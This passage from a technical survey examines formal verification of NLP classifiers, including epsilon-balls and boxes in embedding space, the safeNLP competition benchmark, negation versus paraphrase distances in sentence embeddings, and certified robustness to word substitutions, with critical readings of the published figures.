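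The figure for α,β-CROWN shows that Marabou, although complete, left some true cases undecided, presumably because it ran out of time. If both programs are sound, there were at least 61 such boxes among the 989. (In their overview of the study, Casadio and colleagues write that Marabou verifies more than α,β-CROWN, but their figures show the opposite.)

CORA succeeds almost twice as often with zonotopes as with boxes, because zonotopes can fit more closely around the same sentences. A closer fit may also leave out new sentences, but the comparison does not include generalisability figures for the zonotopes. Marabou and α,β-CROWN do not accept zonotopes as input regions, so nobody knows how much zonotopes would improve their results.

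### Whether the captured sentences are new

Generalisability is meant to estimate how many unseen sentences a region contains, but the test sentences are all automatically generated variants of the sentences that the regions surround. A high score therefore shows that the regions contain close variants of known questions, not that they would contain a question that a user worded independently.

The boxes have a further advantage over balls, because the same procedures generated both the rewordings that shaped the boxes and many of the test sentences. "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" has nine words, so deleting one word can produce only nine sentences. A random deletion for the test set has a one in nine chance of repeating the deletion that shaped the box. A box always contains the sentences that shaped it, so each repeat counts as a success unless someone removes the duplicates.

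Six of the eleven kinds of change in the robot test set are word-level changes. If all kinds are equally common, word-level changes make up about 55% of the test set, more than the 47.67% that the word-level boxes contain. The boxes might therefore contain most of the word-level changes and very few typing errors. A breakdown by kind of change would show whether they do.

Generalisability also assumes that every variant keeps the label of the original, and in the same study human raters sometimes disagreed.

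A stricter test would build the boxes from one set of questions and measure how many questions written by other people fall inside them. For the robot questions, this test could use the utterances in Gros and colleagues' dataset that crowd workers wrote separately.

### Counting only verified regions

The formula for generalisability counts a sentence as captured even if the verifier failed on the region that contains it. For example, if there are two regions and ten test sentences, the verifier could succeed on the first region, which contains no test sentences, and fail on the second, which contains five. Verifiability and generalisability would both be 50%, even though no proof covers any of the ten sentences.

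The balls around the robot questions show that this can happen in practice. At ε = 0.05 they contain 38.47% of the new sentences, but ERAN verifies none of the balls, so its proofs cover none of those sentences. The smaller radius, ε = 0.005, does better, but ERAN's proofs still cover at most 1.95% of the new sentences.

In their later experiment, Casadio and colleagues counted only sentences inside verified regions. They built each box from up to 16 rewordings: five with typing errors, six with word-level changes and five rephrased by Vicuna, an open chatbot model. Vicuna might turn "How long will I be contagious?" into "Will I be contagious for long?". In some runs they first discarded rewordings whose cosine similarity with the original was 0.6 or less. The table gives the results with Marabou.

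| Dataset | Training and boxes | Boxes verified | Rewordings inside verified boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | ordinary training | 2.56% | 2.85% |
| Robot questions | robust training | 15.92% | 19.00% |
| Robot questions | robust training, filtered rewordings | 21.89% | 21.65% |
| Medical queries | ordinary training | 58.71% | 58.82% |
| Medical queries | robust training | 70.61% | 70.05% |
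| Medical queries | robust training, filtered rewordings | 73.47% | 70.60% |

The best results are 21.65% of the robot rewordings (9,530 of 44,013) and 70.60% of the medical ones (10,964 of 15,530). These are much better than was possible with the small balls, and they resolve the objection about unverified regions.

But these results are weaker evidence about new sentences than they appear. The robot test set contains 44,013 sentences, exactly the combined number of typing errors (14,450), word-level changes (17,340) and Vicuna rephrasings (12,223) that Casadio and colleagues generated before filtering. The medical total matches too. They seem to have tested the boxes on the same rewordings they used to build them.

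If so, each verified box contains its own rewordings by construction, and the share of captured rewordings should be close to the share of verified boxes. The last two columns of the table are indeed nearly equal. Only the rewordings that the filter removed, 13% of the robot test set and 4% of the medical one, were not used to shape a box. The results still show that a verifier can prove the correct label for a whole box containing a question and many variants of it, which the smallest balls rarely achieve. They show little about how many other sentences the boxes contain.

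Larger embedding models gave worse results. With vectors from two GPT-based models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, Marabou verified 11 to 12% of the robot boxes and 20 to 25% of the medical ones after robust training. Casadio and colleagues note that these boxes have at least 10⁵² times the volume. If the vectors again have 30 coordinates, the boxes are roughly 54 times as wide, perhaps only because these models produce longer vectors. So volume alone does not explain the lower verifiability.

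### A language benchmark for the verification competition

In 2024 Casadio, Komendantskaya, Arnaboldi and Dinkar used ANTONIO to create the first language benchmark for the annual verification competition. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes it under the name safeNLP. It has one network for the robot questions and one for the medical queries. Both networks have the same small design as in the study and use robust training. The boxes come from typing errors, word-level changes and Vicuna rephrasings. A verifier has to decide whether the network labels every point in a box as positive.

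The benchmark contains 1,080 randomly chosen boxes with a limit of 20 seconds each, which adds up to the six hours the competition allows per benchmark. Seven of the eight tools entered it in 2024. Ladner and colleagues record that it is still in the main track in 2026, and that all thirteen tools entered it. It accounts for almost a third of the cases in that track, but every benchmark has equal weight in the final score, so it counts no more than one with 18 cases.

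Many of the boxes contain vectors that the network mislabels. In 2024 the tool NeVer2 found 526 counterexamples across the four benchmarks it entered. The three non-language benchmarks can account for at most 259 of these, so at least 267 of the language boxes, or a quarter, have a counterexample. The 2025 results of Kaulen and colleagues also include both proofs and counterexamples, and several tools often needed less than ten seconds per box.

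The best verifiers now solve most of the benchmark. Across the main track in 2026, α,β-CROWN left 209 cases undecided, and at least 108 of them were from image benchmarks. At most 101 were therefore language boxes, so it settled at least 979 of the 1,080 language boxes, or 91%.

A counterexample in this benchmark is a list of 30 numbers, and a tool scores points for finding one even if no sentence has that vector. A refuted box therefore doesn't show that the classifier would misclassify a question somebody could type. The competition also doesn't measure generalisability, so a tool gets the same credit for verifying a box that contains many unseen questions as for verifying one that contains only the sentences used to construct it.

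## Other mismatches between distance and meaning

A region of embedding space can contain many sentences and still be a poor specification. A verifier may reject the region because of a vector that no text produces. The region may also contain a sentence that needs a different label, or leave out an ordinary rewording at every radius the verifier can handle.

### Counterexamples that are not texts

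A verifier searches for counterexamples among all the vectors in a region, whether or not they correspond to actual text. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska illustrate this with a drawing of three patches in embedding space. A convex patch surrounds the input and some safe replacements for it, a much larger patch contains attacks that the network withstands, and a tiny patch contains vectors that the network gets wrong. The verifier cannot certify a larger convex patch because it would overlap the tiny one, even if the tiny one contains no word.

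A box can sometimes cover a word's synonyms without including a mislabelled vector that a ball would include. Suppose "good" lies at (0, 0) and two synonyms lie at (0.3, 0) and (0.3, 0.3). The network labels all three words "positive" but mislabels the vector (−0.2, −0.2), which does not represent any word. A maximum-norm ball around "good" needs a radius of 0.3 to reach the synonyms, so it also contains the mislabelled vector. A box from 0 to 0.3 in both coordinates contains all three words but not that vector.

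Suppose the mislabelled vector is (0.2, 0.1) instead. It lies inside the triangle formed by the three words, and every convex region that contains the words also contains the whole triangle. So no ball, box or zonotope around them can pass verification, although running the network three times would show that it labels every word correctly. A non-convex region could exclude the vector, but La Malfa and Kwiatkowska note that such regions take too much computation and that nobody uses them in practice.

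If the counterexample is a word vector, one can look it up in the embedding table, but there is no such table for sentence vectors. A refutation that yields a sentence vector can therefore be as hard to interpret as a vacuous certificate.

Robust training can remove these mislabelled vectors, but when La Malfa and Kwiatkowska used interval bounds to train networks on film reviews, accuracy fell as the training radius grew. They suspect this happens because the training protects every direction around a word equally, including directions that lead to unrelated words.

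### Verified regions with the wrong sentences in them

A ball around "good" that contains "bad" demands the wrong label for "bad". Casadio and colleagues measure how often regions around whole sentences have this fault. Let S₁, …, S_l be regions meant for one class, and let V be the vectors of sentences known to belong to other classes. Then

embedding error = (number of regions Sᵢ that contain at least one vector from V) / l

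A region can pass verification even when it contains sentences that should have different labels. Casadio and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?". Asked to rephrase this, the chatbot model Vicuna produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. Suppose a region contains both sentences and a verifier proves that the classifier labels every vector in it "asking". The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the classifier mislabels the second sentence. The verifier cannot detect this error because it checks the network only against the specification, not against what the sentences mean.

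When a verified region contains inputs of the wrong class, the harm depends on which class the region was meant to cover. A chatbot that says it is an AI when nobody asked is a nuisance at worst. But if a region meant to contain only harmless requests included a dangerous one, the filter would provably let it through. Casadio and colleagues therefore verify only regions for the class that the filter must not miss, and tolerate some false alarms.

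Embedding error was measured by rewording the negative sentences in both datasets and checking whether any of these rewordings fell inside verified boxes. Each box was drawn around a question and its rewordings, and was not an epsilon-ball. The highest rate of boxes containing a negative rewording was 0.09%, or 3 of the 3,400 boxes around robot questions. Those three boxes contained 101 of the 40,270 negative rewordings. None of the 989 boxes around medical queries contained any of that dataset's 12,709 negative rewordings.

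This supports the reply that wrong-class sentences are rare in small regions. The smallest balls contain so few sentences of any kind that they should contain even fewer of the wrong class. Casadio and colleagues add that one could discard the few faulty regions, but this works only for regions that someone has found to be faulty.

However, the rate of 0.09% makes the problem look smaller than it is, because the count covers only verified boxes while the denominator includes all 3,400. The verifier had proved about 744 of them, so about 0.4% of the verified boxes had the fault. For the network with ordinary training, it was one of about 87 verified boxes, or just over 1%. (With counts of one and three, neither rate is precise.)

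Some of the errors may also come from the dataset's labels. One training example, "are robot you you a", is labeled negative because it is ungrammatical, but shuffling the words of a positive question gives something very similar. Another sentence in a faulty box was "You a chump", a shortened version of "Are you a chump?".

Casadio and colleagues point out that the embedding gap also exists outside language. A large ball around a photograph contains pictures that no longer resemble it, and a network that controls a vehicle receives speeds and angles as rescaled numbers that engineers can misinterpret. Those cases are easier to check than a sentence vector, which nobody can read. Anyone can look at a picture from the edge of the ball, and an engineer can convert a rescaled speed back into metres per second.

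### Whether rewordings keep their label

The measurements above treat every rewording of a positive sentence as positive. To test this assumption, Casadio and colleagues had two people rate 290 pairs of an original sentence and its rewording. The raters judged how similar the meanings were, whether the rewording was grammatical and whether the original label was still correct. They could answer "unsure" to the last question. The table shows how often each rater considered the label correct.

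| Dataset | Source of the rewording | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | typing errors and word-level changes | 88% | 85% |
| Robot questions | Vicuna | 78% | 70% |
| Medical queries | typing errors and word-level changes | 90% | 98% |
| Medical queries | Vicuna | 88% | 74% |

The raters called the label wrong for 20% and 24% of the 50 robot questions that Vicuna reworded, and were unsure about the rest. The medical rewordings were less of a problem than the table suggests, because the second rater was unsure about the remaining 26% and never called a label wrong.

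The raters often disagreed about which rewordings no longer fit their original label. Their intraclass correlation on this question was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.43 for grammar, partly because one rater counted typing errors as bad grammar and the other did not. They agreed moderately well about similarity of meaning.

Sentences with similar meanings can have different labels. One robot question ended "does that make you a computer or an actual human?", and its rewording ended "does that make it a machine or a person". Both raters considered the two very similar but said the label had changed, presumably because the new question is about computers in general. Vicuna also reworded some medical queries too literally. It turned "Where did my period go??" into a message that began "I seem to have misplaced my period", and "Hair loss!" into "Baldness is upon thee!".

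These ratings suggest that many boxes contain a sentence with the wrong label from the start. The boxes around robot questions contain between three and four Vicuna rewordings on average. If each rewording independently has a one in five chance of having the wrong label, a box with four of them has a 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% chance of containing at least one mislabelled sentence. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 50 rated sentences, but it is hundreds of times the measured embedding error. The embedding error misses these sentences because it counts only rewordings of negative examples.

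Discarding rewordings with a cosine similarity of 0.6 or less removes a third of Vicuna's robot questions, but it is unclear whether the removed questions are the ones that no longer fit their label. After this filtering, the verifier proved more boxes, and the number of boxes with an embedding error rose from one to three.

### Negations that lie closer than paraphrases

A ball around the word vectors of "the movie was good" cannot contain "an enjoyable thriller", whatever its radius, but a ball around the sentence vector could if distances between sentence vectors matched differences in meaning closely enough.

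Researchers test whether distance matches meaning by comparing a sentence with a paraphrase and with a version that has a different meaning, such as a negation. If the negation is closer in the Euclidean norm, every Euclidean ball around the sentence that contains the paraphrase also contains the negation. If the negation also needs a different label, no correct classifier can be robust on such a ball. Most tests report cosine similarity, which ranks vectors of length 1 in the same order as Euclidean distance. The maximum norm may rank them differently.

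In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which human raters considered almost equivalent. One embedding model gave this pair a cosine similarity of 0.82, but gave the first sentence and its negation 0.94. Across all the models, the negation was closer than the paraphrase in about 23% of cases where people had rated the pair as very similar, and in 52% of cases where they had rated it as roughly similar.

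*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 embedding models on more kinds of change. Its program converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, edits the graph and turns it back into a sentence. The edited sentence was at least as close to the original as a true paraphrase in 29% of cases when the edit was a negation, 31% when it replaced a word with its opposite, and 21% when it swapped roles, as in "The tiger bites the snake" for "The snake bites the tiger".

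The models did much better when the paraphrases shared most of their words with the original. One of them, all-MiniLM-L12-v2, scored 0.92 with these paraphrases and 0.56 with more varied ones, on a combined measure where 1 is perfect. It is closely related to the model that Casadio and colleagues used for their 384-number sentence vectors.

Similar mismatches appear in document search. The *NevIR* test uses pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, with two queries per pair, one matching each document. A model has to rank the documents correctly for both queries, which random guessing achieves 25% of the time. *Reproducing NevIR* (Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) reports that only one of the tested models that turn each text into a single vector beat random guessing, with 39%. OpenAI's larger embedding model scored 22.6%. The reasoning model o3-mini, which processes the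 query and both documents together, scored 77%. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from compressing each text into one vector before comparing them.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) offers an explanation for these results. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but they restate it by replacing most of the words. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" in one instruction left its cosine similarity to the original at 0.96. In all 180 comparisons, a reversal moved the vector less than a faithful restatement did.

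But the reversals in that comparison shared far more words with the original than the restatements did, with overlaps of about 0.72 and 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Frias compared reversals and restatements with equal overlap, the reversal moved the vector further in 29 of 36 comparisons. So reversing the meaning does move the vector, but changing the wording moves it more. The test sets had only ten pairs for each combination of meaning and overlap.

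*MOLDCAST* (2026) used Wikipedia edits that changed whether a claim was true, and made paraphrases by translating sentences into German and back. The contradicting sentence was closer to the original than the paraphrase was for only 1.2% of 3,932 test sentences. The paraphrases had to keep every number and capitalised word, and back-translation probably left much of the other wording intact. Only 1% of the edits added or removed a negation, while 61% changed a number. The result fits Frias's explanation, although it at first seems to contradict the other findings. It suggests that a ball can reach a mild paraphrase before a contradiction, but an independent wording such as "an enjoyable thriller" is a much harder case.

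For vectors of length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.96 corresponds to a Euclidean distance of 0.28. The balls that Casadio and colleagues could certify in 2022 were too small to contain reversals of this kind, since the distance from centre to corner was only a fourteenth of that. But a third of Vicuna's rewordings of robot questions were at a distance of at least 0.89, again assuming vectors of length 1. The comparison is rough, because the two distances come from different embedding models and some of the rewordings had changed meaning. It still indicates that a ball large enough to contain thorough rewordings could also contain many reversals.

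Whether negation matters depends on the task. "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" still asks about the chatbot's identity, so Casadio and colleagues counted negation as a harmless change for robot questions. They left negation out for the medical queries because it is unclear whether "no pain when straightening knee" is still a request for medical advice. A sentiment classifier, however, has to change its answer when "good" becomes "not good". The low embedding error on the robot and medical datasets is therefore weak evidence about sentiment, where sentences on the same topic with nearly the same words can need opposite labels.

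### Training embeddings to separate opposites

Better embeddings could reduce this problem. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) had a language model write four negated and two hedged versions of each of 50,000 sentences. ("I will probably go to school" is a hedged version of "I will go to school".) They discarded versions that differed too much from the original, which left 31,000 sentences, and trained an embedding model to move the hedged versions closer to the original and the negated ones further away. Before training, "Global warming is real" was closer to the contradiction "Global warming is a hoax" (similarity 0.81) than to the paraphrase "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.78). After training, the similarities were 0.39 for the contradiction and 0.85 for the paraphrase.

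The model's score on *NevIR* rose from 8% to 41%, and its average score on 56 general datasets fell only from 58.8 to 57.1. But its score on document search fell from 43.1 to 35.8. Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, found a similar trade-off. They trained four embedding models to separate sentences from versions with a negation, a swapped role or a reversed spatial relation. Search quality fell by 8 to 9% for three models and by 40% for the fourth. The training clearly made negated and spatially reversed versions less similar to the original sentences, but the gains for swapped roles were less certain.

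Cao leaves the embedding model unchanged. The method measures how much each coordinate helps to place paraphrases closer than negations, and gives the helpful coordinates more weight. A verifier could weight coordinates in the same way. If coordinate k has weight wₖ, a maximum-norm ball of radius ε in the weighted space is a box in the original space that extends ε/wₖ in direction k. The box is therefore narrower in the directions that help distinguish paraphrases from negations.

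The developers of a safety filter can use one embedding for the filter and another for search, so unlike the developers of a search engine, they could accept worse search results from the filter's embedding. But moving opposites further away does not by itself bring distant paraphrases closer, and a certificate that covers a thorough rewording needs both.

### Robustness to linguistic rules

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose replacing distance with rules about language. A linguistic rule R takes a text s and a task T and generates a set S′ of texts that are valid inputs for the task. For film reviews, a text is valid if it expresses a judgement about a film, so a recipe for mushroom risotto does not qualify. In principle, an ideal judge who always knows the right answer decides which texts are valid, but in practice a person or a carefully written template has to replace this judge.

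Let p be the network's performance on the task and p′ its performance on a generated text. The network is τ-semantically robust for the rule R and the text s if

average of p′ over S′ ≥ p − τ

For example, a network with a performance of 0.90 and a tolerance τ of 0.05 must average at least 0.85 on the generated texts. A rule for simple negation could turn "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good", "a bad film" or "it is false that the movie is good".

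An epsilon-ball specification requires the same label throughout the region, whereas semantic robustness requires the correct answer on each text that a rule generates, so the label can change when the meaning does. These texts can have any length, and every failure occurs on an actual text. Robustness on a discrete ball is closely related, since a rule can generate the texts in that ball. But no rule can generate the full epsilon-ball, because it also contains points that do not correspond to any text.

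The definition gives up some certainty in return, because it concerns an average and a network can meet it while failing on some of the texts. Running the network on every text in a finite S′ would show exactly where it fails, but only among the texts the rule generates. Somebody also has to write the rule and make sure that the labels are right.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska tested networks on simple negation, mixed sentiment and sarcasm. They filled templates such as "This … movie is not very …" with film genres and adjectives, so they knew the correct label of every sentence. They trained 20 networks of each of four designs on film reviews, and each network had about 40,000 parameters. All four designs averaged about 90% accuracy on ordinary test reviews but only 40 to 48% on negated sentences, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

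They then used interval bounds to train networks for robustness in maximum-norm balls, with the two network designs that this training method supported. The table shows average accuracy on the template sentences.

| Phenomenon | Network design | Ordinary training | Robust training, ε = 0.001 | Robust training, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | fully connected | 40% | 39% | 42% |
| Negation | convolutional | 38% | 50% | 47% |
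| Mixed sentiment | fully connected | 47% | 29% | 28% |
| Mixed sentiment | convolutional | 48% | 54% | 45% |
| Sarcasm | fully connected | 51% | 43% | 44% |
| Sarcasm | convolutional | 48% | 64% | 17% |

Robust training raised the convolutional networks' accuracy on negation, but only to about the level of guessing. It made the fully connected networks much worse at mixed sentiment. The convolutional networks' sarcasm results varied so widely between training runs that the averages of 64% and 17% mean little. On sentences collected by other researchers, robust training again brought no consistent improvement.

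Unsurprisingly, the networks did not learn about negation from these balls. The embedding vectors spread over a distance of about 3.17, and even the larger radius is only about 0.3% of that. The ball specification also never requires a network to change its answer when a word such as "not" appears. Still, the results are evidence against the hope that smoothness around known texts carries over to harder sentences.

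Training on examples of each phenomenon worked better for some designs. It raised accuracy on negation from 48% to 64% for LSTMs and from 48% to 60% for networks with attention. Fully connected and convolutional networks barely improved, and LSTMs became worse at sarcasm. In a separate experiment with 30 networks, training on negation raised accuracy on unseen negated sentences from 49% to 55% and lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews from 90% to 88%.

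BERT did far better without special training for these phenomena. After ordinary training on the same film reviews, it scored 79% on negation, 70% on mixed sentiment and 85% on sarcasm, although its accuracy on ordinary reviews was also about 90%. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska suspect this is mainly because BERT was pre-trained on large amounts of text. A very deep LSTM without that pre-training also reached 90% on ordinary reviews, but only 58% on negation.

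## Specifications built from word substitutions and edits

A specification can start from a set of text changes that should preserve the label, rather than from a region of vectors. One then proves that the network gives the same answer on every text these changes produce. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues published proofs of this kind in 2019 in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, as did Huang, Stanforth and colleagues in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*.

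### Listing the texts first

For a text x, let S(x, i) be the substitution set of its i-th word. It contains the words that may replace that word, and the word itself. The specification reads:

f(x′) = f(x) for every text x′ whose i-th word is in S(x, i), for all i

This statement covers finitely many texts, so in principle one could check it by running the network on each of them. But ten words with six choices each give 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 texts, which would take nearly 17 hours at a thousand texts per second. For the IMDB film reviews that Jia and colleagues used, the median number of variants is 10³¹ and the largest is 10²⁷¹.

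They therefore compute bounds that hold for all the variants at once:

1. For each position in the text, take the vectors of all words in the substitution set.
2. For each coordinate, record the lowest and the highest value among these vectors. The resulting intervals form a box that contains every listed word.
3. Carry the boxes for all positions through the network together, using interval bound propagation.
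4. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the label is correct for every combination of listed words.

LSTMs and attention layers multiply pairs of numbers that are each known only to lie within an interval. To bound the result, Jia and colleagues multiply each endpoint of one interval by each endpoint of the other and keep the lowest and highest of the four products. If one factor lies in [−1, 2] and the other in [3, 4], the products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the result lies in [−4, 8].

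In the invented three-word vocabulary, "good" lies at (1.0, 0.2), "great" at (1.2, 0.5) and "bad" at (0.9, −0.05). If "great" may replace "good", the box runs from 1.0 to 1.2 in the first coordinate and from 0.2 to 0.5 in the second. This box excludes "bad", but any maximum-norm ball around "good" that reaches "great" also contains "bad". The classifier x₂ − 0.1 has a minimum of 0.1 on the box, so the proof succeeds and covers "great".

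Almost every vector in this box belongs to no word, just as in a ball. But the box is drawn around a list of texts chosen beforehand, whereas a ball is chosen first and must then be checked to see whether it contains a second text. A proof for the whole box therefore covers every listed text. The extra vectors make verification less precise, because the proof can fail even when the network labels every listed text correctly. A successful proof is vacuous only if the list offers no replacement for any word in the text.

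### Boxes that are too large

The loss of precision can make a proof fail even when the classifier labels the words correctly. For example, a classifier that computes x₂ − x₁ + 0.9 and answers "positive" above zero gets 0.1 for "good", 0.2 for "great" and −0.05 for "bad", so it labels all three correctly. But the box around "good" and "great" has a corner at (1.2, 0.2), where the result is −0.1. The proof fails because of this corner, even though no word has that vector.

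The convex hull of the two words is the straight line between them, and it avoids that corner. A weighted sum over a convex hull reaches its lowest value at a corner, and here the corners are the two words. One can therefore compute the sum for each word and keep the lowest result, without constructing the hull. For this classifier the results lie between 0.1 and 0.2, and the proof succeeds.

Jia and colleagues benefit from the same effect. They add a trainable layer that processes each word separately, and they draw the boxes around its outputs. The layer can learn during training to arrange the words so that the boxes fit them closely. When they left the layer out, or drew the boxes before it, they could not train a convolutional network (one that applies the same weights to each short stretch of text) to more than 52.2% certified accuracy on their development reviews.

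Huang and colleagues faced a further difficulty because they allowed at most δ replacements per text, a limit that a box cannot represent. If one variant changes the first word and another changes the second, the smallest box around both also contains the text with both words changed. For a long sentence, a box meant to cover one typing error therefore contains texts with an error at every position.

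Their solution starts from the convex hull of the original text and all variants with exactly one replacement. For δ replacements, they stretch this hull away from the original by a factor of δ. To see why the stretched hull contains every permitted text, let x₀ be the original and let d₁ and d₂ be the changes to its vectors from two replacements at different positions. Then

x₀ + d₁ + d₂ = ½(x₀ + 2d₁) + ½(x₀ + 2d₂)

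so the text with both replacements lies halfway between two corners of the hull stretched by a factor of 2. The corners themselves usually correspond to no text. The number of corners grows only with the number of single replacements, while the number of texts grows exponentially with δ. In the film-review sentences from SST, a sentence has at most 206 variants with one typing error, but up to 1,436,026 with as many as three.

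### Training for certificates

Networks with ordinary training almost never pass these tests, so both groups trained their networks to reduce both the bound on the worst-case error and the ordinary error. Jia and colleagues began with boxes shrunk to a point at the original word and gradually enlarged them to full size. Starting with full-sized boxes lowered certified accuracy by 5 percentage points.

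The table shows their results for convolutional networks on 1,000 IMDB reviews. The attack is a genetic algorithm that searches for an error by combining and mutating word replacements. The true share of reviews on which the network withstands all substitutions lies between the last two columns.

| Training | Correct under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary, with randomly reworded examples added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
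| Certified | 75.0% | 74.2% |

After certified training, the two figures are less than a point apart, so the bounds are nearly tight on this network. Certifying all 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took over three hours. Certified training lowered ordinary accuracy from 89% to 81%. On SNLI, a dataset where the network decides whether one sentence follows from another, the best certified accuracy was 72.7%, and ordinary accuracy for that type of network fell from 83% to 79%.

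Huang and colleagues showed experimentally why attacking a model is a poor substitute for proving it robust. They allowed up to three typos per SST sentence, each replacing a character with one next to it on the keyboard, and checked every variant by brute force.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Correct under attack | Correct on every variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
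| With random typing errors | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| On examples found by the attack | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| On the bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The exhaustive check finds errors on most sentences after training on attacks, even though this method looks slightly better than training on the bounds when judged by the attack alone. One network changed its answer when "you've seen them a million times" became "you've sern them a million times", and the attack missed this error. The last column comes from running every variant, so it measures actual robustness rather than the share that the bounds could prove.

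The difference was much smaller for word replacements. The model was robust to every variant for 74.6% of sentences after training on attacks and 76.5% after training on the bounds. The substitution sets were also much smaller, with at most 5,136 variants per sentence. Brute force is feasible at that size, so a proof is useful only when there are long texts or large substitution lists.

### Deeper networks and recent work

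Interval bounds loosen with every layer, which has kept these methods to small networks. Casadio and colleagues list five deterministic methods, published between 2019 and 2023, that handle word or character changes, all tested on networks with around 100,000 parameters. When *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried interval bounds on BERT, they became too loose to give any result. DeepT uses zonotopes, which are tighter, and certified small transformers against synonym replacement, but it had not been scaled to BERT's size either.

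Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, took a different route for LSTMs and convolutional networks. They compute a limit Mⱼ on how steeply an output F can change with input coordinate j, and a limit Tⱼₖ on how quickly that slope itself can change. If the input moves by δ, they obtain

|F(x + δ) − F(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

The inequality is correct, but if M limits the slope everywhere between the two inputs, the first sum alone is a valid bound. The second sum is never negative, so adding it can only loosen the bound. Any benefit from the second sum must come from training, where Bouri and colleagues penalise large values of both M and T to make the network smoother.

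Their introduction reports a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% on a dataset of Yahoo questions. This figure is the share of 1,000 correctly classified texts on which one particular attack failed, not the share proved robust. Experiments by Huang and colleagues show how far such a figure can be from the share of texts that are actually robust. Ordinary accuracy on the Yahoo questions was 63.3%, compared with 72.6% after standard training.

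The comparison with earlier methods is also doubtful. For every earlier method in the results, accuracy under attack is lower than ordinary accuracy, as expected if the attack ran on all texts. On the Yahoo questions, the new method's accuracy under attack is more than 20 points higher than its ordinary accuracy. If the earlier figures refer to all texts, the comparable figure for the new method is 0.907 × 63.3%, or about 57%, which is below the best earlier method's 67.3%. Bouri and colleagues' definition of the measure would apply to every method, so either the definition or the older figures need explaining.

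### Deletions, duplicates and other rules

Substitution sets keep the number of words fixed. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021) removed this restriction with ARC, a method from *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*. Users describe the permitted changes as rules in a small language that the same researchers had introduced in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*. Each rule specifies which words it applies to, what may replace them, and how many times it may apply.

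Take the text "to the movie" with two rules, each usable once. The first deletes "to" or "the", and the second replaces "movie" with "film" or "movies". There are three options for the deletion, counting no deletion, and three for the last word, so the rules produce nine texts. Because an LSTM reads the words in order, ARC can handle these texts together:

1. After the first two words, ARC sorts the possible hidden states by the rules used so far. Without a deletion there is one state, for "to the". With a deletion there are two, for "to" and "the", and ARC draws one box around both.
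2. For the last word, it continues from each of these groups with "movie", and separately with a box around "film" and "movies".
3. It draws a final box around all the resulting states and checks that the label is the same throughout.

Merging states keeps the number of LSTM steps proportional to the length of the text, but it also adds states that no text produces. For example, if one group of texts gives a state between 1 and 2 and another gives a state between 10 and 12, the merged interval runs from 1 to 12.

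The table gives results for LSTMs on SST2, a two-class version of the film-review dataset. Each rule could apply up to twice. "Robust" is the share of test sentences for which the network classified every permitted text correctly. Zhang and colleagues again determined this by brute force.

| Permitted changes | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Certified | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete minor words, replace synonyms | ordinary | 84.6% | 4.6% | 68.9% |
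| Delete minor words, replace synonyms | ARC | 82.5% | 72.5% | 77.0% |
| Duplicate words, replace synonyms | ordinary | 84.6% | 0.5% | 55.1% |
| Duplicate words, replace synonyms | ARC | 80.2% | 55.4% | 64.0% |

The ordinary networks were robust far more often than ARC could prove, so most of the gain in certified accuracy comes from making the network easier to analyse, and a smaller part from making it more robust. When Zhang and colleagues raised the limit to five duplications and five synonyms, allowing up to about 10 billion variants of a sentence, ARC still certified 41.7% of the test set.

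They also compared ARC with POPQORN, which can only certify balls. To cover up to three synonym replacements, they gave POPQORN a ball large enough to reach the furthest synonym. On a network trained with ARC, POPQORN certified 22% of 100 sentences and ARC certified 67%. POPQORN crashed on 45% of the sentences, so the result reflects the software as much as the shape of the region. On a network with ordinary training, POPQORN crashed only once and did better, certifying 28% to ARC's 5%. Its tighter bounds evidently mattered more in that case than its unnecessarily large ball. POPQORN took 12.7 minutes per sentence, and ARC took a sixth of a second.

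### Counting changed words

If the rules limit only the number of replacements, the result can again be a radius, measured in whole words. *TextVerifier* (Sun and Ruan, 2023) searches for the smallest number of listed replacements that changes the label. It runs the network on every text with one replacement, then on every text with two, and so on. Each round completed without a label change raises the lower bound, while an attack supplies an upper bound. The search can stop at any time and still give valid bounds.

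For one Yelp restaurant review, the lower and upper bounds started at 1 and 9 words and met at 3. The method needs no access to the network's internals, so it works on BERT, where interval bounds fail. For over 850 of roughly 900 sentences that BERT classified correctly, the lower and upper bounds met once the search had covered pairs of replacements.

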